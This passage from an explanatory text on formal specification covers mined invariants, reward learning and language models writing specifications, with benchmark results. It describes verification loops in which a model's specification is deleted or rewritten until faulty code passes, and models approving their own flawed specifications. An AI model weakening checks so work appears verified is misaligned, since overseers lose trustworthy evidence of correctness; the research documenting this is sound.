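(1 − 1/r)ˢ

With r = 100 and s = 100, this probability is 0.37, so the absence of zero means little. If the limit is 1 per cent, s must be greater than ln 0.01 / ln 0.99, or about 458.2, so Daikon reports "x is never zero" only after 459 samples. That limit is high for a tool that may check millions of candidates, and Ernst and colleagues recommend a much smaller one. A limit of one in a million would require 1,375 samples.

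Passing this test does not make a rule 99 per cent certain, as the researchers point out. The calculation assumes that zero is as common as any other value. If x is zero once in 10,000 runs, 459 samples will miss it 95.5 per cent of the time, and Daikon will report a false rule. Dangerous inputs are often rare, so safety specifications are especially prone to this error.

In a second experiment, two programmers had to extend a 563-line C program that had no comments. Daikon had analysed 100 of its 5,542 test cases. The programmers expected one array index to always be smaller than another, but Daikon reported only that it was smaller or equal. They looked up the runs where the two were equal and found that the program had written past the end of a 100-entry array. Nobody seemed to have noticed this bug before, despite the thousands of tests.

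The inferred rule was too weak because some of the runs contained the bug, and Daikon could not distinguish them from correct runs. The programmers found the error by comparing the rule with their own expectation. Accepting Daikon's output as the specification would have permitted the overflow. The researchers later removed the faulty runs and ran Daikon again.

### Treating deviations as likely bugs

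In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001) infer rules from source code without running it, so they can examine paths that no test reaches. They look for what they call programmers' beliefs, which are assumptions the code depends on. For example, a line that uses a pointer makes sense only if the pointer is not null, meaning that it refers to something.

Some beliefs are certain, and if two of them contradict each other, the code has an error whichever one is right. One Linux driver checked whether a pointer was null and, if it was, used the pointer to print an error message. We can tell that this is wrong without a specification of the driver.

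Other beliefs are only probable. If a program takes a lock and later releases it, the programmer may think the two calls belong together, or the pairing may be a coincidence. The checker assumes the rule holds everywhere and counts how often the code follows it. If the code pairs the calls in 999 cases out of 1,000, the rule is probably real and the remaining case is probably a bug. The checker lists the most convincing reports first, and a person works down the list until too many are coincidences.

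With six checkers of this kind, Engler and colleagues found hundreds of errors in Linux and OpenBSD. The checkers recovered all the rules that the group had earlier written by hand, and ten to a hundred times more. This is strong evidence that rules inferred from common practice can help people find bugs, but weaker evidence that they would do as a specification, because a method that looks for exceptions can't find a mistake that everyone makes.

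### A bug that every run contains

Suppose a hospital's programs read patient records through a shared library. Before opening a record, a program should call `authorise`, which checks that the user may see it. Nobody wrote this rule down, and the developers of every program forgot the call. Each recording then looks something like this:

```
login() = 17
open(17) = 5
read(5)
close(5)
logout(17)
```

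The method of Ammons and colleagues would learn from such recordings that a program must log in, open a record, read it, close it and log out. Daikon, which counts function calls, might add that the number of calls to `authorise` is always zero. A search for deviations would find none. The mined specification is too weak, because a verifier could prove that all the programs meet it although they let any user read any record. It is also too strong, because if a developer later added the missing call, the verifier would reject the corrected program, as the automaton has no arrow for `authorise`.

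Even if one program in a hundred makes the check, the step that removes rare arrows would probably delete that path. A checker looking for the pattern "login, then open" would then list the only correct program as the likely bug.

The web page for Ammons and colleagues' project, *Specification Mining*, acknowledges that the miner might learn bugs and describes two defences. The miner learns from recordings, which contain fewer bugs than source code, and it takes a kind of vote on what programs commonly do. Both defences depend on bugs being uncommon in the recordings.

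Many security holes rarely show up, because the program or processor misbehaves only when somebody attacks it. Deutschbein (2021), in *Mining Secure Behavior of Hardware Designs*, mined rules from recordings of x86 processors. Some of these rules would have blocked the Memory Sinkhole attack if the processors had followed them. The flaw behind this attack dated from the mid-1990s, but nobody demonstrated it publicly until 2015. Mining helps here because the rules exclude any behaviour that the recordings don't contain.

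But knowing the attack made it much easier to recognise which rules mattered. As Deutschbein notes, miners do not distinguish security from ordinary correct functioning, and they can produce far more rules than people can review. Before an attack is known, the rule that would stop it may be listed among many accidental regularities.

### False alarms in 200 Java projects

*How Good are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) is the largest test of mined rules in practice. It covers 199 specifications of how programs should use Java's standard library. Researchers had written 182 of them by hand from Java's documentation, and other researchers had mined the remaining 17 from recordings of running programs. Legunsen's group ran about 18,000 handwritten tests and 2.1 million generated ones on 200 open-source projects, while a monitoring tool reported every violation.

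They then inspected violations by hand and sent the apparent bugs to the projects' developers, who could accept or reject them. *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, a later and fuller account by Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues, says the inspection and reporting took about 1,200 hours. The main results were as follows.

| | Handwritten | Mined |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 182 | 17 |
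| Violations reported by the tool | 5,263 | 1,141 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| False alarms among those inspected | 82.81% | 97.89% |
| Specifications that led to a bug | 11 | 3 |

These figures are only weak evidence that people write better specifications than miners do. The 200 violations of mined specifications were a random sample, but the 652 violations of handwritten ones were not. The researchers skipped 4,611 violations because they came from 21 handwritten specifications that were broken, incapable of finding real bugs, or certain to give false alarms. Counting the skipped violations as false alarms raises the false-alarm rate for handwritten specifications to about 98 per cent, the same as for mined ones. The comparison also included only 17 mined specifications, too few to represent specification mining in general.

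The result for handwritten specifications held up in a second study of 18 larger and more actively maintained projects. The group left out the 21 bad specifications and inspected all 742 violations, of which 85.95 per cent were false alarms. Again, only 11 specifications led to a bug.

The monitoring was still useful, since developers fixed or accepted 76 of the 95 bugs that the group reported in the main study. One was in TestNG, a widely used testing tool, which looped through a shared list without locking it against changes by other threads. People looking for bugs can tolerate many false alarms if they have time to sort through them, but in a proof, a false rule can make a correct program impossible to verify. The study also does not assess rules that are too weak or missing, because these produce no violations to inspect.

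### Language models that read the code

A language model can propose a specification after reading a program, without recordings or templates. *Beyond Basic Specifications?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure as a loop. The model reads the program and guesses preconditions, postconditions and other annotations. A verification tool then checks whether the program satisfies them. If it doesn't, the system deletes the annotations that failed or asks the model to rewrite them, then tries again.

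One of their examples is a C function that adds up the decimal digits of a number. It repeatedly takes the last digit, adds it to a total, and removes it from the number. The specification defines the sum of digits in almost the same way:

digit_sum(n) = 0 if n ≤ 0, and otherwise (n mod 10) + digit_sum(n / 10),

where the division drops the remainder. The postcondition is that the function returns digit_sum of its input. This is correct, but it largely restates the program.

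Suppose the programmer had made the function stop adding as soon as the number has one digit left. For 345, it would then return 5 + 4 = 9 instead of 12. A model that describes the code faithfully would define a digit sum with the same mistake, and the proof would succeed. A better model might infer what the function is for and write the correct definition. It has an advantage over the miners here because it was trained on many other programs and can draw on what such code usually does. But then the proof fails, and the verification loop deletes or rewrites the specification until the faulty program passes. The seL4 team faced the same temptation, but in this loop nobody asks whether the code or the specification is wrong.

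Chen and colleagues found that deleting annotations was more efficient, while rewriting corrected more errors and gave more expressive specifications. Some of the specifications they studied use axioms, which the verification tool accepts without proof, so a false axiom can make the whole verification worthless.

A successful proof can also hide a gap in a specification of correct-looking code. Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoFraming*, give the example of a short C function that should add two numbers from an array called `buf` and store the result in a place called `eaten`. Leaving out its checks on the input, it does this:

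```
*eaten = buf[0];
*eaten = *eaten + buf[1];
```

A language model wrote a contract that required only that the function return 0 or −1, the codes for success and failure. The verification tool proved the contract completely, although the contract didn't include any requirement about the sum. Preguss, an earlier system that combines a language model with program analysis, added the requirement that the function change nothing except `eaten`. The tool proved this contract completely too.

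Suppose the array contains 3 and 5, and the caller has the function store the result in the array's second entry. The first line overwrites the 5 with 3, and the second line computes 3 + 3 = 6 instead of 8. The contract allows this call, so Zhou and colleagues correct the contract by adding a precondition that `eaten` must lie outside the part of the array that the function reads.

One could also correct the code to compute the sum before storing anything, and require a result of 8 for every call. The precondition puts the fault on the caller, while the stronger postcondition puts it on the function. The code alone doesn't show which one the programmer intended.

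The missing condition belongs to the frame, the part of a specification that states which memory a function may change, which inputs affect the result, and which memory regions must not overlap. Researchers have mostly judged generated specifications by how many of the verifier's proof goals succeed, but a specification with a defective frame can still score well on this measure. On 84 functions from real C systems, the contracts from Preguss satisfied 94.0 per cent of the goals, but only 28 functions had a frame without errors.

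Zhou and colleagues raised this to 78 functions by calculating the frame with conventional program analysis and forbidding the language model to weaken it. When they gave the model the results of the analysis but let it write the frame itself, only 54 came out without errors. These figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro; with GPT-5.2 they got 77. Newer models may well need less help, but the gain came from settling part of the specification before the model began to search for something provable.

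In this study, an error-free frame is one that passes the verification tool's checks, which does not imply that anyone compared the specification with the author's intention. Comments, manuals and written requirements can record some of that intention, so other systems translate those as well.

### Reward learning

Safety specifications for AI systems often concern what people value, which no program contains. Reward learning tries to infer it from human behaviour. A reward function gives better outcomes higher numbers, and the learner looks for one that would explain people's choices. This has the same form as inference from execution traces, with human choices in place of recorded function calls. If reward learning worked, one could try to prove that an AI system respects the preferences in the learned function.

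Take an operator who must reduce the load on an electricity grid. One action is to cut power to a factory that has agreed to this in advance, and the other is to overload a transformer. The operator always chooses the factory. Here are three reward functions that fit this behaviour:

| | Cut power to the factory | Overload the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 1 | 0 |
| R₂ | 1 | −1,000 |
| R₃ | 0 | 0 |

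Under R₁ the operator has a mild preference, and under R₂ the overload is a disaster. Under R₃ the operator doesn't care, so any choice is consistent with R₃, including always making the same one. No amount of further observation would rule out any of the three.

However, R₁ and R₂ differ in new situations. Suppose an AI system finds a plan that saves money. The plan has a 99 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1.5 under both R₁ and R₂, and a 1 per cent chance of overloading the transformer. The alternative, cutting power to the factory, is worth 1. Under R₁ the plan is worth 0.99 × 1.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 1.485, so the system should adopt it. Under R₂ it is worth 1.485 − 10 = −8.515, so the system should refuse. If R₂ describes what the operator wants, a proof that the system follows R₁ would not protect the operator.

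Dalrymple and colleagues report that most sources of data are insufficient to identify a single reward function, even with infinite data, and they cite work on the problem going back to Ng and Russell in 2000. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding 10 to every number in R₁, for instance, changes none of the decisions in this example. The ambiguity is dangerous when it leaves the system's behaviour undetermined in situations the data does not cover.

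Real people are inconsistent, which gives the learner more information but requires an assumption about how they make mistakes. A common assumption is that a person chooses action a over action b with probability

P(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(a) − R(b))))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If the operator chooses the factory 90 per cent of the time, then β(R(a) − R(b)) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The data determines only this product. With β = 1, the difference in reward is 2.2, but if the operator is often tired or distracted and β is 0.01, it is 220. With a negative β, the operator actually prefers the overload and usually chooses wrongly. That sounds absurd, but it is our knowledge of people that rules it out, and the recorded choices do not. The operator might also be following a company rule, in which case the choices reveal the company's preferences.

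Dalrymple and colleagues write that many reward-learning algorithms are highly sensitive to such assumptions. They conclude that reward learning needs much more work before it can be a reliable source of specifications.

Asking the operator questions can remove some of the ambiguity. If they would refuse a 1 per cent risk of an overload in return for the savings, R₁ can't be right. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the situation as a game in which the person and the AI system have the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. To do well, the system has to learn from the person's actions and feedback, and it has a reason to seek more information when it is uncertain. One could then specify that the system must provably benefit the person. But the proof would still need a model of how the person's behaviour relates to what they want, so most of the problems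 of reward learning would remain.

A learned reward function is usually also hard to inspect. The expert in the X11 experiment could compare a six-state automaton with a page of English and see that they agreed. A reward model is typically a neural network that turns descriptions of outcomes into numbers, and the operator could not tell by examining it how it scores an overloaded transformer.

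## Translating plain-language requirements with language models

A written requirement can state directly what a program is for, while code and recorded behaviour show this only indirectly. In verified code generation, a language model translates the requirement into a formal specification, writes a program, and writes a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker rejects any proof that contains a mistake, so the model can try again. However, the checker can't verify that the specification captures the requirement.

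### Intent formalisation

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses that term for translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. One example is the request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop every repeated number and return 1, 3, 4. A user who wants the second result can specify it in several ways, from the least complete to the most:

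- A test gives one input and the expected output, such as 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 4.
- A code contract is a condition that the program checks while it runs, on whatever input it receives.
- A logical contract is a condition that a verifier must prove for every possible input.
- A specification in a domain-specific language, a notation for one kind of task, is so complete that a tool can generate correct code from it.

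Lahiri distinguishes this from autoformalisation, the machine translation of a complete plain-language statement into a formal one. Requests to a coding assistant are rarely complete, so a few tests at the ambiguous points may be the easiest way to settle what the user meant. Researchers have mostly studied autoformalisation because programming exercises come with complete statements.

For the duplicates request, Lahiri gives a code contract with two conditions. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. This rules out 1, 2, 3, 4, which settles the ambiguity the contract was meant to settle. But the contract is still too weak. It accepts 4, 3, 1, 1, because neither condition covers the order of the result or repetition within it.

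### One requirement, two specifications

Codeforces, a website for programming contests, has a problem that goes roughly as follows. Given positive integers l and r, where r − l is odd, split the integers from l to r into pairs so that the two numbers in each pair have no common divisor greater than 1. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, include it in a benchmark of how well language models write specifications for Verus, a verifier for programs in Rust. A faithful postcondition has two parts:

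- every integer from l to r appears in exactly one pair;
- for every pair (a, b), gcd(a, b) = 1, where gcd is the greatest common divisor.

A simple program pairs l with l + 1, l + 2 with l + 3, and so on. No number is left over, because the range contains an even number of integers. The core of the proof is that any number that divides both n and n + 1 must also divide their difference, which is 1. A verifier would need more detail, but the example now includes every stage of the pipeline.

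The model GPT-5.3 Codex got the first part right. Instead of the condition on the greatest common divisor, however, it wrote one equivalent to this:

a mod 2 ≠ 0 or b mod 2 ≠ 0

This means only that a and b are not both even. The type checker, which confirms that each expression combines the right kinds of values, accepts both this condition and the correct one.

A program could pair the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on. Each pair adds up to l + r, which is odd whenever r − l is odd, so one number in each pair is always odd. The program therefore provably meets the model's specification. But for the range from 3 to 6 it returns (3, 6) and (4, 5), and 3 divides both 3 and 6.

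### Running specifications on contest data

Agarwal and colleagues caught this mistake because someone's program had once given the same wrong answer. Codeforces lets contestants "hack" each other by submitting inputs designed to break a rival's program that has passed the official tests. The researchers collected these inputs and the resulting outputs. Combined with the official tests, these gave them valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs for each of 581 problems. A specification counts as correct only if it accepts all the valid inputs and right outputs and rejects all the invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

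Verus specifications are logical formulas, which a computer can't ordinarily run. The researchers extended a tool that compiles them into Rust code, for example by turning "for every i from 0 to n" into a loop. The evaluator first uses the verifier to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a test. If the verifier can't prove either, the evaluator runs the compiled version.

Each of six models had $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. They could test drafts on three sample tests, all of which a correct specification accepts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8 per cent of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1 per cent. The three models with downloadable weights solved between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. If the researchers had tested only valid inputs and correct outputs, Codex would have scored 76.6 per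 cent, so about a quarter of the specifications that would have passed were too weak.

Codex could often solve problems that it specified incorrectly. The researchers had its Python programs for 187 such problems in which each input has a single right answer, and 153 of the programs passed the tests. Codex's results also varied between attempts. Over three attempts at the whole benchmark, it specified 75.6 per cent of the problems correctly at least once, but only 34.8 per cent all three times.

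An easier way to score specifications is to have a language model read them and judge whether they match the requirement. When Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 (26 per cent) of the 191 that compiled but failed a test, and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every test. A judge other than Codex might do better, but this experiment did not try one. Running the specifications also misses any error that no test exposes. That risk was smaller on Codeforces, where the organisers already knew the right answers and contestants had spent years looking for wrong ones.

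### Comparing with a reference specification

Two older benchmarks compare the model's specification with one that people have checked. Both use Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 problems, each with a reference specification and tests, and its evaluation combines attempted proofs with testing. The best general-purpose model in the study, OpenAI's o3, wrote a correct program for 72.6 per cent of the problems and a correct specification for 52.3 per cent, but found a proof for only 4.9 per cent, so proofs looked like the main obstacle at the time.

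*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test with 161 problems. The model writes a specification without seeing the reference specification, then must prove that the two are equivalent. The evaluation uses no tests or judges. In the original experiments, the best system proved equivalence for 3 problems, and no system completed the whole pipeline for more than one.

Much of the difficulty came from the reference specifications themselves. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on CLEVER and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. The agents could also prove programs correct far more often than earlier systems, for up to 92.3 per cent of the problems with sound references.

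Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, describe a faulty reference for the area of a triangle with side a and height h. In ordinary notation it reads

a = 0 ⇒ (area = 0 and (a ≠ 0 ⇒ 2 · area / a = h))

The reference specification for the area of a triangle with side a and height h has a misplaced bracket, so it requires nothing unless a is 0. It allows a triangle with side 2 and height 3 to have an area of 999. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a specification that correctly requires the area to be ah/2, but nobody could prove it equivalent to the reference because the reference is wrong. Thakur and colleagues had specifically tried to exclude specifications that allow vacuous solutions.

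Expert reviewers have missed similar errors. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required that every element of the result be in both lists and that no element appear twice. The reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. Automated tests with altered outputs exposed the gap.

A reasonable specification can fail to match even a sound reference. On the 80 CLEVER problems that passed the audit, Claude Opus 4.6 produced an acceptable specification for 78 over three runs, but proved equivalence to the reference for only 65. In most of the other cases, the plain-language description could reasonably be read in more than one way, for instance about how to handle unusual inputs. Sosso and colleagues then asked Claude to write out every admissible reading of 105 problems. It produced 290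 candidates, of which 15 matched the reference. The figure of 78 is less certain than the 65 because it rests on the agents' own judgement, which the researchers inspected.

Two specifications may be equivalent even if a tool fails to prove it. For a problem about adding two integers, Nair and colleagues' tool could not prove that "result = x + y" is equivalent to the reference specification, which was essentially "result − x − y = 0".

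One study tested four ways of prompting GPT-5.6 Sol on all 350 problems from VERINA and CLEVER. On VERINA, between 85 and 96 per cent of the attempts type-checked, but the equivalence checker found a proof for at most 2.1 per cent of the specifications it compared. The true success rate could be almost anywhere between these figures. Tests should have narrowed this range, but 357 of the 469 recorded failures came from errors in the evaluation software, so the results mainly show the limits of the measures.

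Tests of outputs can miss a faulty precondition. Suppose the requirement is to return some integer y greater than a given integer x. The postcondition y > x scores perfectly on such tests, and it still does if someone adds a precondition that is always false, even though every program then meets the specification. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a specification accepts the inputs that users need, as Agarwal and colleagues do.

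### Training on specifications that run

Tests can also be used to train models if running them takes little computation. This is difficult in Lean because many natural statements of a postcondition can't be executed. For example, a postcondition might say that no integer greater than 1 divides both a and b. A program could check the same property by computing their greatest common divisor and checking that it is 1. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each postcondition with a runnable version and states a theorem that the two agree on all valid inputs. Once the theorem is proved, testing the runnable version also tests the original.

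They applied this format to 3,037 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and kept 300 for evaluation. They then fine-tuned two open-weight Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The reward depended on whether the output compiled, passed its tests and satisfied language-model judges. The table gives the percentage of specifications that were acceptable on a single attempt.

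| Model | AUXSPEC's own test set | VERINA, no tests in prompt | VERINA, tests in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8 | 42.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8 | 69.2 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | 4.5 | 7.2 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 65.7 | 84.5 | 91.9 |

The trained model had an advantage on AUXSPEC's own test set because its training used the same format and acceptance rules. It still led Claude Opus 5 by about six points on VERINA, which is a fairer comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 42.1 to 85.1 per cent on the same problems when it was given a few examples of right and wrong behaviour. Many of its failures were therefore probably due to uncertainty about what the specification should contain or how to write it, rather than a lack of logical skill.

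Some errors got past both the tests and the judges. Attempts to prove the equivalence theorems exposed mistakes in 31 of the 3,037 problems. One researcher then reviewed the 300 evaluation problems by hand and found errors in 21. In nine cases, both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding, so proving them equivalent could not reveal it. Two researchers also reviewed 100 specifications that the trained models had written and the automatic checks had accepted. They confirmed 90, and all the errors were in the condition that defines which inputs are valid.

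### A requirement next to faulty code

People often want to verify a program that already exists. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models write specifications, each from a requirement and a C program, without telling them whether the program was correct. Human contestants had written the 1,403 programs for 500 problems, and 903 were faulty. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that each program met its specification. If the specification is faithful, the proof should succeed for a correct program and fail for a faulty one.

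On correct programs, adding the requirement made verification less likely. Across the three models, Frama-C verified 22.7 per cent of the programs when the model had seen only the code, and 18.5 per cent when it had seen both. One problem describes a figure that starts as a single cell and grows at each step by all the cells that touch its sides. The program computes the size of the nth figure as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When it also saw the requirement, it defined the size step by step:

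r(1) = 1, and r(n) = r(n − 1) + 4(n − 1) for n ≥ 2.

This follows the requirement more closely, but Frama-C could not prove that it agrees with the formula. A system that selects specifications by whether the proof succeeds would choose the copied one.

For faulty programs, the researchers counted a specification as faithful if verification failed and the specification accepted fewer than 60 per cent of the program's wrong results in tests. Even by this lenient standard, which agreed only moderately with human reviewers, each model produced faithful specifications for about a quarter of the faulty programs. More seriously, some faulty programs passed verification: 33 with GPT-5.5's specifications, 69 with DeepSeek V4 Pro's and 83 with GPT-5.4 mini's. For each model, over half of these specifications described the program's mistaken behaviour as the requirement, and the rest were too weak.

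Feedback from the verifier and a judge helped the models more reliably on correct programs than on faulty ones. On faulty programs, GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications was highest after the first round of repair and then fell. Loops that infer specifications from code alone carry the same danger, and giving the models the requirement did not remove it.

The researchers also tried HoarePrompt, in which a model describes in plain language what is true at each point of a program and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 recognised 87.5 per cent of the correct ones and wrongly approved 6.4 per cent of the faulty ones. On the full set, Frama-C with GPT-5.5's formal specifications wrongly approved a smaller share of the faulty programs, 3.7 per cent, but verified only 25.2 per cent of the correct ones.

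VeriAct, a system for Java that Misu and colleagues published in 2026, also addresses specifications that pass verification but are wrong. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it checks preconditions and postconditions separately to see whether each is too weak or too strong. It does this with Hoare triples, which combine a precondition, a piece of code and a postcondition.

### Recurring errors and stronger models

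When the models in these studies make mistakes, they often leave out the one condition that makes the problem hard. In another Codeforces problem, the task is to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. Codex's specification required a rectangle made from the available sticks but omitted the requirement that P²/S be the smallest possible, so a program could meet it by returning any such rectangle.

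Preconditions have the same problem. In one task, at least n − 1 of the n given rectangles are guaranteed to share a common point. Codex and Gemini both wrote preconditions that checked each rectangle's coordinates but omitted this guarantee. The resulting specifications are too demanding, because a correct program relies on the guarantee and nobody can prove the program correct without it. Specifications that reject correct answers are also common. Gemini described the output of one geometry problem with a complicated union of intervals that excluded valid solutions, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 correctly described it column by column.

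Stronger models generally make fewer errors. The best single-attempt score on VERINA, without any special training or help from tests, rose from 52.3 per cent in 2025 to 77.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Models still fail more often on harder problems. In Verus-SpecGym, Gemini's success rate fell from 90 per cent on the easiest problems to 50 per cent on the hardest, though there were few problems in the hardest group.

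The study of C programs is less encouraging, since GPT-5.5 wrote faithful specifications for 26.0 per cent of the faulty programs and the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini did so for 24.6 per cent. The real difference is probably larger, because the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning and could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, many of them because they were too complex. GPT-5.5 also let through fewer than half as many faulty programs as GPT-5.4 mini.

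### From contest problems to whole systems

All these benchmarks use short, self-contained programs. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that contest statements are usually more detailed and less ambiguous than requirements in industry. There has been some progress on larger software. Lahiri cites VeriStruct, which verified nearly all the functions in 11 Rust modules for data structures such as linked lists and hash maps. But these are textbook components whose purpose is well known, and Lahiri still lists scaling beyond benchmarks as an open problem.

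Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) show in *AfterVibe* how many requirements an ordinary code change can involve. They studied 72 sessions in which developers at a company wrote code by conversing with an AI assistant. In an example based on one session, a developer reworked a tool that deletes a customer's leftover records. From the conversation and the finished code, a language model extracted a plain-language specification with 34 requirements, including one to count failed attempts to read a record separately from failed attempts to delete it. Another AI agent then rebuilt the tool from this specification alone and satisfied all 12 of the researchers' independent conditions, while an agent that worked from the developer's own summary satisfied three.

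The summary explained the main idea of the change but left out rules that the developer may never have put into words, so even a perfect translation of it into logic would have left them out. Whoever wrote the longer specification, by contrast, had the finished code to read, so some of the 34 rules may describe accidents of the code rather than anything the developer wanted.

If each of the 34 requirements had the same probability p of being translated correctly into logic, and the errors were independent, the whole specification would be right with probability p³⁴. That is about 3 per cent for p = 0.9 and 71 per cent for p = 0.99. Reaching 90 per cent would take a p of about 0.997. The calculation is crude because errors tend to cluster, a single contest problem already combines several conditions, and requirements can conflict or depend on one another. Still, it suggests that a success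 rate that looks excellent on a benchmark may be far too low for a whole system.

Larger systems also lack the labelled examples that made the best measurements possible. Codeforces has official answers and a long record of wrong ones, and a few examples in the prompt doubled one model's score. For the power grid discussed earlier, nobody has a list of operating plans labelled safe and unsafe. To label them, people would first have to agree on the baseline, the period and whose risk counts.

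## Checking that a specification says what was meant

No proof can show that a specification matches an intention, but people can compare the specification with partial evidence of the intention, such as known correct answers, properties that users expect, or an expert's judgement. Each comparison misses some errors, so it makes sense to use several, starting with those that take the least effort.

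### Running the specification on examples

Suppose a function should return the largest element of a list. Anyone can tell without reading the specification that 3, 7, 5 should give 7. We can then check which of the ten digits each candidate postcondition accepts as the result r for this list.

| Postcondition | Digits accepted for 3, 7, 5 | Wrong digits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any r will do | 0 to 9 | 0 of 9 |
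| r is at least as large as every element | 7, 8, 9 | 7 of 9 |
| r is an element of the list | 3, 5, 7 | 7 of 9 |
| r is an element and at least as large as every element | 7 | 9 of 9 |
| r is larger than every element | 8, 9 | 7 of 9 |
| r is the second entry | 7 | 9 of 9 |

The first three postconditions are too weak. Requiring both that r is at least as large as every element and that it belongs to the list leaves only 7. "Larger than every element" rules out the right answer. "The second entry" is also wrong, but it gives the right answer here because the largest element happens to come second. The list 7, 3, 5 would expose the error.

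Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, turned this idea into an automatic measurement called symbolic specification testing. It needs a postcondition φ and a set of tests, each an input i with a right output o. The postcondition is correct for these tests if φ(i, o) holds for all of them. The tool then replaces each o with several wrong outputs o′ and computes

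completeness = (number of pairs (i, o′) that φ rejects) / (number of pairs tried).

A specification that fails the first check is too strong, and one with a low completeness score is probably too weak. The method is symbolic because a program verifier decides whether φ holds, so it also works for conditions that a computer can't check by running them, such as ones that must hold for every integer.

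The score depends on the choice of wrong outputs. With the nine wrong digits, "at least as large as every element" scores 7/9, or 0.78. Lahiri's prototype instead changes an integer by randomly adding or subtracting a number between 1 and 10. The same postcondition rejects every output made by subtracting and none made by adding, so it would score about 0.5.

Lahiri tried the prototype on specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Other researchers had labelled these specifications wrong, weak or strong. With a few exceptions, those labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. Some of the exceptions were due to human error. One specification labelled strong was for a function that finds the largest difference between any two elements of a list, but it required only that no difference exceed the result, the same error as in the second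 row of the table. In other cases the specification was right and the test was wrong, because someone had miscopied the cube of 5 as 25.

Most of the work is in finding the right answers, which was easy for these exercises. Some tests are also hard for verifiers. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, a verifier has to check every smaller number that might divide it. The prototype could handle only 64 of the 153 specifications, though mostly because its method of reading Dafny files was crude.

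One can also write the tests in Dafny itself. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that tests which the verifier checks without running the program are effective at revealing incomplete postconditions. When a test calls a function, Dafny can use only the postcondition to reason about the result. If the postcondition of a maximum function requires only that the result be at least as large as every element, Dafny can't prove that the result for 3, 7, 5 is 7, because 8 also meets that requirement. But such a test would also fail for a specification that deliberately permits several answers, like the one for seL4's scheduler.

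### Trivial specifications, faulty programs and expected consequences

A verifier can check whether a specification is trivial without any known answers. It can check whether any input meets the precondition, whether every valid input has an acceptable output, and whether the postcondition ever rejects anything. In the example, the second check fails on the empty list, because no result can belong to it, so the specification needs a precondition that the list is not empty. These checks take little human effort, but they catch only extreme errors. With that precondition added, "r is an element of the list" passes all of them.

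Mutation testing is more demanding. It introduces a fault into a correct program and checks whether the verifier can still prove that the program meets the specification. Suppose the program goes through the list and remembers the largest value so far, starting with the first entry. Changing the starting value to 0 makes it return 0 for a list of negative numbers. This result satisfies the weak postcondition, since 0 is larger than every element, but violates the full one.

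Some changes don't affect the program's result, such as replacing the remembered value when the program finds an equal one. The proof should then succeed, so somebody may have to inspect each altered program that passes. Mutation testing also measures only how tightly a specification constrains the program. If the specification and the original program both mistakenly describe the smallest element, the verifier may reject every faulty variant even though the specification is wrong.

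Another check is to state a property that users expect and try to prove that it follows from the specification. The seL4 team did this for security with their integrity and confidentiality theorems. For the largest element of a list, we expect exactly one right answer. Suppose r and s both meet the full postcondition. Then r ≥ s because s is in the list, and s ≥ r because r is in the list, so r = s. This argument fails for the weak postcondition, which doesn't require r or s to be in the list.

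Rearranging the list also shouldn't change the result, which rules out "the second entry". But "the smallest element" has both properties. To exclude it, somebody has to think of another property, for example that adding a larger number changes the result. Proofs like these cover every input, but they can't reveal an error that violates none of the stated properties. They can also take a lot of work, as the confidentiality theorem for seL4 did.

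### Arm's processor manual

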